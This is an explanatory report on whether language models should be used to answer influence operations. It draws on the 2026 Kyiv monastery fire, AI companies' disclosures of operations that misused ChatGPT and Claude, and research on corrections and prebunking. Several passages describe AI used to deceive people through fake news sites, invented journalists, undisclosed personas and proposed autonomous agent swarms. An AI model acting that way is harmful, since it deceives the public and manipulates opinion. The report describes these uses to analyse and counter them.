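# Should AI developers deploy language models to counter influence operations?

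## What is proposed: ways a model could answer an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a target public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and sometimes their own. Language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can answer the claims these operations spread, and some researchers have proposed using them to do this. A case from the summer of 2026 shows what this would involve.

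In the early hours of 15 June 2026, Russia fired drones and missiles at Kyiv, and the main cathedral of the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra, an 11th-century monastery, caught fire. Moscow denied hitting the site the same day and blamed a US-made Patriot air defence missile fired by Ukraine, Reuters reported in *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery* (2026). The Ukrainian fact-checking project StopFake collected other claims from Russian outlets, including that President Zelensky had deliberately destroyed the church "on British instructions" and that someone had planted drone fragments on the roof in advance. Two pictures that spread on X, Facebook and TikTok appeared to show photographers on nearby rooftops who had known the strike was coming. *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* (Paternoster and Thomas, 2026) identified copies with German and Greek text. Both pictures carried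 an invisible watermark that OpenAI's image generators add to their output, and both showed a green cathedral roof, though the real one is brown.

It is clear that a Russian attack damaged the monastery, but less clear exactly how. The Security Service of Ukraine, in *SSU shows wreckage of ‘Geran’ drone used by russia*, reported finding the engine and fuselage of a Russian attack drone at the point of impact. The Polish research institute OSW, in *The Kyiv Pechersk Lavra in flames* (2026), also attributes the damage to the Russian attack, but infers from its small extent that falling debris caused it. OSW adds that both sides used the fire in the information war. A good answer to the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" therefore has to reject the premise without treating one belligerent's forensic account as settled. When the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard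 put that question to popular chatbots, every one of them rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

In that test, however, somebody asked a question, whereas most people who scroll past a picture of a man with a tripod presumably don't. The more ambitious proposals are meant to reach those people.

### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intention. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Whoever had the rooftop pictures made as "proof" of a staged attack produced disinformation, while a reader in Athens who shares them in good faith spreads misinformation. An influence operation differs from both because it is defined by coordination and, usually, concealment, so it can use only true stories if the operator picks them well.

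The monastery case only partly fits the definition. The Russian defence ministry spoke in its own name, which is open propaganda. The accounts that pushed the pictures look more like an operation, but neither Paternoster and Thomas's check for Euronews nor The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* established who made them. A model that reads a single post can check its claim, but it cannot tell from the post whether one office runs the forty accounts repeating it. In practice, the proposals are therefore ways to answer claims, and finding the operation behind them is separate work.

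Counterspeech means answering harmful or false speech with more speech rather than removing it. The term is common in work on hate speech, where Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues point out in *The role of AI in Counterspeech* that such replies, unlike deletions or bans, do not directly interfere with freedom of expression. Counterspeech against false claims takes two forms. Debunking corrects a claim after people have seen it, while prebunking, or inoculation, uses a weakened example to warn them beforehand about the claim or the technique behind it. Prebunking needs a pattern to warn about, and in this case StopFake lists earlier occasions on which Russia blamed Kyiv for the results of Russian strikes, so a warning could go out before the next famous building is hit.

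### How a model checks a claim

A model that finished training in the spring of 2026 contains nothing about a fire in June, so it depends on web search for recent events. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and software places text from those pages in the model's input next to the question. The model then composes an answer word by word from all of this, usually with links. If the search returns poor pages, the answer will tend to be poor too. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found, as NPR reports, that AI tools err more often on questions where questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse. Such questions are called data voids. The model can also write a sentence that none of the linked pages supports. It consults only text, while a human checker can also question people. The Kyiv Independent asked the churchman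 who first shared one suspect picture of the fire where he had got it, and he said someone had sent it to him but he no longer remembered who. A model with a search tool can find that out only after a reporter has published it.

### Five forms of deployment

The same fact-check can reach people in very different ways. The table lists the five that matter for this report, with the names used throughout.

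| Form | Who starts the exchange | Who sees it | Who can overrule the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering accurately in a private chat | The user, by asking | The user alone | The user, who can check the links and disbelieve; the developer, later |
| A public fact-check on request | Any user who calls on the model under a post | Everyone who reads the thread | Nobody beforehand; afterwards other users can contradict it, and the platform or developer can withdraw it |
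| A note that people must rate before it appears | A program that drafts a note, after users have asked for one | The raters, then everyone who sees the post | The raters, before publication |
| An unsolicited message labelled as AI | Whoever runs the model | The recipient, and bystanders if the message is public | The recipient can ignore it; the platform can remove it |
| An undisclosed persona | Whoever runs the model | The target and bystanders, who take it for a person | The operator alone, unless the platform detects the account |

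The companies say their models already try to answer accurately in private chats. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and asks for "evidence-based information from reliable sources", and Anthropic gave a similar account of its model Claude. Nobody reviews the answer before the user reads it, but the user can challenge it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he says usually produces a better answer. The company can also step in later. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which the AI summaries in its Bing search engine had failed, those queries stopped producing summaries.

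A model can also fact-check a post publicly when a user asks, giving the same kind of answer to an audience. On X, users reply to a post by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true, and Grok's answer appears in the thread, although the post's author never agreed to the exchange. One sceptical reader of the rooftop pictures could have used this to alert all the others to the green roof.

A model could draft notes that people must rate before they appear. According to X's documentation, outside developers' programs can propose Community Notes, the short texts that users write and rate to add context to posts. BetaNews explains in *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* that a program's draft is scored the same way as a person's and appears, marked as AI, only if people with different perspectives find it helpful. The formula that looks for such agreement is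 called a bridging algorithm. Waiting for people's ratings delays the note.

The clearest proposal for an unsolicited message labelled as AI comes from David Rand, a professor at MIT Sloan, who with two colleagues had a model debate people about conspiracy theories they believed. In an article by Walsh, *MIT study*, he suggests that social media companies could have models find such theories and debunk them where they are posted, which might persuade an account's followers as well as its owner. A gentler version is a post on a forum such as Reddit that invites people to try to convince the AI that they are right. Rand says little about labelling, but both ideas work with a label. Prebunking also mostly needs unsolicited messages like these, since few people ask for a warning about a claim they have never heard.

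A model could also post as an undisclosed persona, without a label identifying it as a model. Its account would have a name, a face and an invented past, such as that of an Orthodox churchgoer from Thessaloniki, and it would express doubt in comments under the rooftop pictures. The appeal is that a reader who discounts a machine or a newspaper may still listen to someone who seems like himself. But a few hundred such accounts under one operator would be an influence operation by the definition above, even if everything they wrote were true.

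### The case for deployment

The most obvious argument for using a model is speed. The rooftop pictures were online on 15 June. The news agency AFP had published a fact-check by 25 June, and Euronews published its own on 3 July. Olga Yurkova, a co-founder of StopFake, told The Kyiv Independent that propagandists aim to flood the information space "during the first hours after an event". A model answers in seconds, to any number of people at once, and in most of the languages they read. It can also find evidence in one language and summarise it in another. Caulfield recalls a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish, which a chatbot found and summarised for him. A model can also fit the evidence to the person. Rand argues that conspiracy theories seem so resistant to facts because each believer holds a slightly different version for different reasons, so a general rebuttal fails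 to address most of them.

The argument for answering quickly is weaker than it looks, because data voids are also most likely in the first hours. On the morning of 15 June, a search would have found Moscow's denial, Kyiv's accusation and not much else. The Ukrainian security service released its photographs of the wreckage only after the Russian ministry had made its statement. A fast and honest answer would have been that nobody outside the two governments yet knew what had struck the roof.

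The other argument for deployment is that the fact-checkers who do this work now are losing money and staff. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, records that on 7 January 2025 the company announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, under which it paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. The closure of the American aid agency USAID then reduced media funding in much of the rest of the world. In February 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). It found that 45% had lost revenue during 2025 and 38% had cut full-time staff, compared with 15% the year before. Three quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's programme, which continues outside the United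 States, supplied on average 34% of their income, down from 45.5%, and TikTok's share fell by more than half, to 5%. Some organisations depend on Meta much more. Francisco's *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (2026) describes the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had Meta as its primary source of revenue. The organisations also covered less. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%, and every other topic declined as well, though the Network cannot tell whether organisations lacked the resources to cover these topics or chose not to.

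Fact-checking has shrunk only modestly. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), conducted for the Duke Reporters' Lab, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 at the end of 2016. In 2025 ten projects opened and more than thirty stopped. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, calls the losses so far "incremental", and 62% of the organisations in the Network's survey said their audience had grown.

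On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Meta says on its page *Community Notes* that it will move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident that the notes work, but it has given no date. The Oversight Board objected the next day that notes are not an adequate replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checks, as The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta replies that in the United States it now labels twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers did. These are mostly different posts, however. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X.

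The Board's objection applies to language models too. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on such questions when fact-checking articles are in their training data, and a model with web search needs somebody to have written the page it finds. The decline of human fact-checking therefore makes a substitute more desirable but also removes some of the material it would depend on. Although 53% of the surveyed fact-checking organisations have built AI tools into their work, only 6% expect AI to take the lead in it within three years.

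### The case against

An automated system repeats its mistake wherever it runs, so it can mislead more people than a fact-checker who gets one story wrong. Meta's systems made such a mistake after the monastery fire, though nobody has reported that a language model was involved. AFP had examined three pictures, the two from the rooftops and one of the burning cathedral that also appears to be at least partly AI-made. Meta's systems then attached AFP's "false" rating to other posts about the fire, including authentic photographs and accurate reports of the attack. Those posts appeared lower in users' feeds, and some lost their advertising income. Meta blamed a technical error and removed the ratings.

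People may also resent the correction. Obermaier and colleagues warn that readers may find AI-written counterspeech impersonal or manipulative, that it may provoke a backlash, and that automated replies can flood the discussions they are meant to improve. Deployment also raises a concern about power, because if hundreds of millions of people settle questions of fact by asking one model, their judgments will depend on that system and its owner. This is known as epistemic centralization, and it would be a problem even if the model were usually right. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026), in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, note that fact-checkers already face the question of who decides what is true, and that the turn to AI makes it more pressing. Finally, some forms of deployment resemble the influence operations they are meant to counter. Undisclosed personas are the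 clearest example, but mass unsolicited messages come close even when they are labeled.

### Whose decision it is

A platform can label posts on its own site, rank them lower or take them down. A government can pass laws and pay for campaigns, but it is often a party to the dispute, as both governments were in June 2026, and in many countries the constitution limits what it may do about speech. A model developer decides how its model behaves, including in other companies' products, and sets the terms on which a ministry, charity or campaign may use it, but it has neither a platform's authority nor a government's. Some companies both run a platform and develop models, as Meta does with Facebook and Meta AI.

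The developer can decline to use four of the five forms, or forbid its customers to try them. It can't avoid the fifth, the private chat, because people will ask a chatbot about the monastery whether or not its developer has a policy on influence operations. Even a refusal to answer leaves the premise of their question unchallenged.

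## What influence operations do and how many people they reach

How much a model could achieve by responding to influence operations depends on what those operations tell people and how many people they reach. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies. Operators use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda, so the company behind the chatbot can read their plans, drafts and internal memos. It sees much less of what happens after the content is posted on other companies' platforms. In 2024, OpenAI said that five operations it had banned had found no substantial audience. Farooq (2024) asked in *Content Warfare* how OpenAI could be sure.

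The companies also miss whatever operators do with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

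### How an operation works

Operators often begin by building places to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude wrote articles for the sites and rewrote real journalists' stories, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The results ran under the names of invented reporters. Because the politics varied so much, Anthropic judged the network to be a commercial service, though it could not confirm who the customers were. The Russian network CopyCop has built more than 300 such sites, some posing as fact-checking organisations, according to the security company Recorded Future. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* explains that CopyCop generates the text with models on its own machines. Some of that text may end up in the material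 that chatbots draw on.

Fake accounts then make the content look popular by liking, reposting and commenting on it. LKM had more than 250 of them for commenting alone. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company sold access to about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, and that the company's software made each account behave like an ordinary user's for a while before using it in the operation. The operator could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

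The most effective operations, however, get real people to spread the story, which hides its origin. Researchers call this laundering. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that used this method, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark". The operators told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the report, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess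 support for Bandera.

The same operators appear to have controlled a research centre whose Latin American employees did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

AI played a fairly small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that both this operation and an Iranian one it exposed the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Iranian operators got more out of ChatGPT. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in small and medium-sized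 outlets. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

### The breakout scale and measured reach

Investigators commonly grade influence operations by where their content has travelled, using the scale Ben Nimmo proposed in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Outsiders can observe this while an operation is still running. The examples below are ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to operations they disrupted.

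| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a group of accounts on X |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | LKM's news sites: at least 8,913 articles, little visible engagement |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian outlet Rybar, which has 1.4 million Telegram subscribers |
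| Four | Mainstream media | The Iranian articles under invented names |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None that OpenAI has disclosed |

A higher category does not mean a larger audience. One operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian sect leader detained in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because some Argentine news sites had published its articles. "Fish Food" reached only Category Three despite Rybar's huge following. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also points out that the scale works better for operations that aim to go viral than for those that befriend people or settle into a community.

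Most operations the companies have caught reached few people. Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because it stopped several operations before they had built an audience. "Stop News", a Russian operation that used AI newsreaders, had 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). Its 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or the media had cited them. Such figures can also overstate an operation's reach. In another case, OpenAI suspected that somebody had hijacked and renamed an account with 17,000 followers, in which case those followers had probably signed up for something else.

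How many people see a post seems to depend less on the quality of the writing than on who posts it. A "Fish Food" operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI considers the difference in followers a likelier explanation for the gap than the AI-generated text. The same would apply to a model writing rebuttals. Hardly anyone will read them if they come from a new account, however many the model produces, whereas a fact-check under a popular post can be seen by that post's readers. A model can't reach some audiences at all, such as radio listeners, who have no thread in which to ask for a fact-check. The widest authentic reach in Anthropic's cases came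 through state media, including radio and television. In the Central African Republic, an operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner had founded.

Influence operations may be getting better at breaking out to wider audiences. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted that none of the first five operations OpenAI disclosed scored above Category Two. "Dark Clark", disclosed two and a half years into OpenAI's reporting, was its first Category Five. But investigators may also have become better at tracing stories, and the companies choose which cases to publish. Operators' own claims of success aren't reliable evidence either. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that the "Dark Clark" team had claimed credit for events it had nothing to do with.

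### Exposure and opinion in the 2016 US election

An operation can reach many people without influencing them. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to measure an operation is to compare what people did with what they would have done without it. The best-known attempt to approximate this comparison concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election.

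In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users who had answered surveys at different points in the campaign. They collected the posts that appeared in these users' timelines and counted those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments. They then examined whether users with more Russian posts in their timelines changed their views more.

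One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts, and ten per cent accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about four Russian posts a day and the median respondent received none. The average respondent also received 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Donald Trump already, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their polarization or their vote.

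This is good evidence that Russian tweets did not directly swing many votes, but the study could have missed other effects. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to show much about the effects of very heavy exposure. The study counted a post as an exposure if it was in someone's timeline, whether or not they read it, and did not assign exposure at random. It also covered only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Most importantly, the study compared people who received more Russian posts with people who received fewer. If a journalist or a candidate had picked up a Russian story, which is how the Bandera story travelled from Lima to a Polish politician, it would have reached both groups, and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

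### Would swarms of AI agents change this?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept the finding about 2016 but doubt that it will hold (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They attribute it to the limits of human operators, who are expensive, slow and poor at learning from their mistakes, and they expect AI swarms to remove those limits. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices and adapt to people's responses in real time. It needs little human supervision and can work across platforms.

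Older networks of fake accounts gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time. Agents in a swarm could each write differently, join a small community and stay there for months, while the operator tested many versions of a message and kept the ones that worked. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could shift opinion without offering any evidence. They expect these harms mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is behind a post.

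So far nobody has documented a swarm of this kind operating at scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes memory, planning and consistent personas as already emerging, but fully autonomous networks as "not yet proven to be widely deployed". *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by NATO's strategic communications centre, argues that anyone could build one today from commercial tools. It illustrates this mainly with a walkthrough of a seven-day health scare, which it does not tie to any known operation. Anthropic tested whether its model Mythos Preview could run such a campaign and found that it still needed substantial human direction, according to the summary in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. That was an earlier model, though, and the limitation may not last.

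A better reason for doubt is that operators have rarely been short of text. LKM published in about 20 languages and still found almost no readers. Whether swarms would reach more people therefore depends on whether agents can win followers and trust by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues think they can. The disclosures so far do not show agents doing this, but that is weak evidence because a swarm that passed for a real community would be the hardest kind to catch.

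Schroeder and colleagues are sceptical of answering malicious swarms with benevolent ones, because social media tends to reward outrage and fear over careful argument, and because honest actors cannot use the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective.

### The risk of spreading an obscure claim

If most operations reach few people, answering them can make things worse. Someone with a million followers who replies to a tweet with 57 views introduces the claim to a new audience. An operation ranks higher on the breakout scale when mainstream media cover it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that fact-checks and official denials were among the signs that "Dark Clark" had broken through. Some operators may want to be exposed, because news that fake accounts are everywhere also makes people distrust real ones.

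These disclosures do not show how often corrections do this. Staying silent can also do harm. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, "Dark Clark" released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it, which seems to have been its best option.

The risk of introducing people to a false claim while countering it varies with the form of deployment. A private chat carries little risk because the person asking has already seen the claim. A fact-check on request carries somewhat more because it may draw attention to the thread. Unsolicited messages and advance warnings carry the most. If exposure is as concentrated as it was in 2016, a warning sent to everyone would introduce many people to the claim. A developer could wait until a claim has spread beyond its original community, but would then lose some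 of the speed that makes models attractive. Warning about a technique, such as faked leaks, avoids repeating a particular claim.

### Content that a verdict does not reach

A careful reader could show that the rooftop pictures from Kyiv were false, but much of what influence operations publish can't be disproved. One Russian operator generated an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and OpenAI found from his instructions that he wanted to annoy Donald Trump's team. The article's claim is an opinion that some people may sincerely hold. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows that accounts of probable Chinese origin posted about data centres and electricity prices in the United States, which many Americans were already complaining about. Some of the accounts' invented personas encouraged a real influencer who criticised the country, so the influencer's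 opinions were genuine but some of the support for them was fake.

The Bandera story is an even harder case. If a Polish reader had asked a chatbot whether a school in Peru had really held an event featuring Bandera, the correct answer, going by the Peruvian press report, would have been yes. That answer would have confirmed the event without telling the reader about the Russian email that apparently caused it.

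Such a reader needs to know who arranged the story. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for coordinated behaviour, which also means platforms don't have to decide what is true. Anthropic connected the LKM sites this way, finding that they shared hosting and had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. A chatbot can tell this to someone who asks about one of the sites, which will probably help them more than a verdict on any single article.

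## Laboratory experiments on corrections and warnings written by people

Answering an influence operation helps only if the answer reduces readers' belief in false claims. Psychologists have tested for decades whether corrections and warnings written by people do this, and their results give a baseline for judging what a model could add. The results probably overstate how well these texts work outside the laboratory, because participants, unlike most people scrolling through a feed, have agreed to read them.

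### Continued influence

In the standard experiment, participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause, a later one retracts it, and the participants then answer open questions about what happened and why. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a story about a warehouse fire, used by Johnson and Seifert, in which an early statement implies that carelessness was to blame. After the retraction, people still use carelessness to explain the fire, even if they remember the retraction and even if the experimenter warned them beforehand that false information tends to keep influencing people. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

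This may be partly because a retraction alone leaves the fire unexplained. Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled experiments on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, covering 56 samples and 27,996 people. The average effect was small (0.16 on a scale explained below), but interventions worked better when they checked specific claims or offered another explanation of the event (Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*). For the Kyiv monastery, the other explanation would be a Russian drone or its debris, but a correction written on the first morning could not yet have offered it with confidence.

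A correction can work even if the false claim continues to influence people. In an experiment described in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative false claims equally. But the negative claims had initially changed people's attitudes more, so more of their influence remained. Much of what influence operations publish consists of accusations, which may often keep some influence after they are corrected.

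Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, compared corrections that only called a claim false with corrections that also attributed it to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake. They found no evidence that either explanation helped. Telling readers that a false story came from a Russian operation may therefore add little to telling them that it is false. Naming the source could still help with a true story that an operation planted, like the Bandera event in Peru. The format of a correction also seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared different formats in four experiments, reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

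### The backfire effect

For some years researchers feared that a correction might strengthen the false belief, either because it repeats the claim and makes it more familiar or because people defend their views when challenged. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes this as an even greater concern than continued influence.

Larger experiments have mostly not found that corrections backfire by increasing false belief. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, review the evidence and conclude that backfire after debunking is rare, inconsistent and hard to replicate. They trace many early reports of it to small samples and unreliable questions. Unreliable questions produce noisy answers, and the noise sometimes looks like a rise in false belief.

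Stasielowicz is more concerned about conspiracy theories, since some of the interventions he reviewed seemed to strengthen belief in them. But many of those experiments were small, and when there are many small experiments, a few will show the opposite of the true effect by chance. A developer has little reason to expect that correcting a claim will usually strengthen belief in it. A correction could still introduce an obscure claim to people who had never heard it, which is a separate risk that remains even though the backfire effect has failed to replicate.

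### Do corrections work for science?

In 2023 Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, on false claims about science. They concluded in the abstract that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". The pooled effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so zero was a plausible value. That figure comes from a corrected version, which they issued after finding mistakes in their coding. Papers that cite the original version give d = 0.19.

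The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.39, about 65% of the people who read a correction believe the claim less than the average person who did not read one. If the correction had no effect, the share would be 50%.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that the near-zero result came from averaging two different effects. As an invented example, suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that Ukraine staged the monastery fire. Those who have heard nothing about it average 10, those who have seen the claim average 50, and those who have seen the claim and then a correction average 30. The correction effect is the fall from 50 to 30, which is 20 points. The persistence effect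 is the remaining gap between 30 and 10, also 20 points. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and pooled it with correction. In this example, +20 and −20 average to zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

In general, if a false claim raises belief by D points and a correction removes a share r of that rise, the correction effect is rD and the persistence effect is (1 − r)D. Their average, with persistence counted as negative, is (2r − 1)D/2. This is zero when the correction removes half the rise and positive only when it removes more. Most of the real experiments measured just one of the two outcomes, so the pooled figure also depends on how many experiments measured each. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the procedure to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight the dieter failed to lose.

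Chan and Albarracín estimate the correction effect at d = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data with a model that allows for several results coming from one study, and he separately estimates the persistence of false beliefs after correction at 0.39. He advises against citing any of these averages because the experiments differ too much for an average to be meaningful. The safe reading is that corrections clearly reduce false beliefs about science but that much false belief remains.

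Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling in a published reply. They had used "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, so a correction that leaves half of the belief in place has only half succeeded. Their preregistered aim was also to learn when corrections work better or worse, and pooling let them use more data because only 28% of the experiments had measured both outcomes. These are fair points, but "not successful" is still a poor description of a correction that removes a substantial part of a false belief.

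Their other reason concerns unpublished results. The correction data seemed to lack experiments in which corrections had failed, while the persistence data seemed to lack experiments in which little false belief had survived. The gaps no longer showed when Chan and Albarracín combined the two sets, but opposite gaps can hide each other in a combined chart even when both remain. The missing experiments suggest that the true correction effect is smaller than 0.39.

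The two sides also disagree about the harm done. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers (35%) that took the meta-analysis to mean that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín accept only six. They dispute, for example, a paper by Chomanski that cited them in support of "the ineffectiveness of the intervention", because they say it was referring to the pooled debunking effect and not to the correction effect. Readers of the abstract could easily have missed that distinction.

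The practical disagreement is small. Chan and Albarracín write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. Two weeks after the exchange appeared, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, published a consensus statement with colleagues for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025).

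The meta-analysis also found that corrections did worse on politically polarised topics and better when they were detailed, which may matter more for influence operations. But Chan and Albarracín drew these comparisons mainly from the same pooled measure, so they too may fail to separate how much a correction achieved from how much false belief there was to remove.

### How long a correction lasts

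Most experiments measure belief minutes after the correction, but Alexander Coppock and colleagues questioned participants again later. In eight experiments during the 2020 US election campaign, with 17,629 participants in total, they showed some participants false claims and fact-checks. They reported that 66% of the fact-checks' initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

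The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects both figures. It reports that 48.9% of the effect remained after a week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, though the later estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. That estimate is an average over the six claims that the researchers followed for that long. Only one correction still had a detectable effect, which had hardly faded. It concerned a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children from their families.

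The fact-checks changed beliefs roughly thirteen times as much as they changed feelings about the people and institutions involved, which shifted by only 0.80 points on the researchers' rating scale. An operation that wants voters to dislike a candidate could therefore succeed even if every story it told were corrected effectively. But the false claims had shifted those feelings by only 0.74 points, so the fact-checks had little to undo.

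A model could repeat a correction as its effect fades, which newspapers rarely do. In a private chat, however, it could do this only if the user came back and asked again. Repeated unsolicited messages would eventually annoy people, and these experiments don't show how much repetition they would tolerate.

### Inoculation theory

Prebunking is modelled on vaccination, in which a weakened dose of a disease prepares the body for the real one. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos that follow this model. Each video warns viewers that somebody may try to mislead them, explains why a particular trick is misleading, and shows a harmless example of it, the "microdose". The examples are funny and fictional, including a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*, because a political example might make viewers defend their side.

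A warning that explains how propagandists shift blame to victims could apply to events that nobody has predicted, whereas a warning that Russia will blame Ukraine for its next strike covers only that claim. *Citizens Versus the Internet* recommends the general approach of warning about techniques, especially where fact-checking is costly or unavailable, as it is in the first hours after an attack. The sender also doesn't have to rule on a disputed event. Biddlestone and colleagues want people to be able to judge information without relying on central "arbiters of truth", a description that fits a company whose model answers hundreds of millions of people.

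The sender still has to decide what counts as a trick, and honest people use some of the same techniques. A truthful report of a massacre will be emotional. A candidate's criminal record can be a good reason to distrust him, even though mentioning it is a personal attack.

There is little evidence on which kind of warning works better. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* compared a video about false facts, a video about misleading rhetoric and a video that combined them. All three worked better than a control video, but none was clearly better than the others, perhaps because the scripts were too similar. In Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, checking specific claims worked better than teaching general rules of scepticism, and effects were larger when the arguments addressed the beliefs the questionnaire measured. Both findings from the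 meta-analysis favour warnings about specific claims when the sender knows which claims people will encounter.

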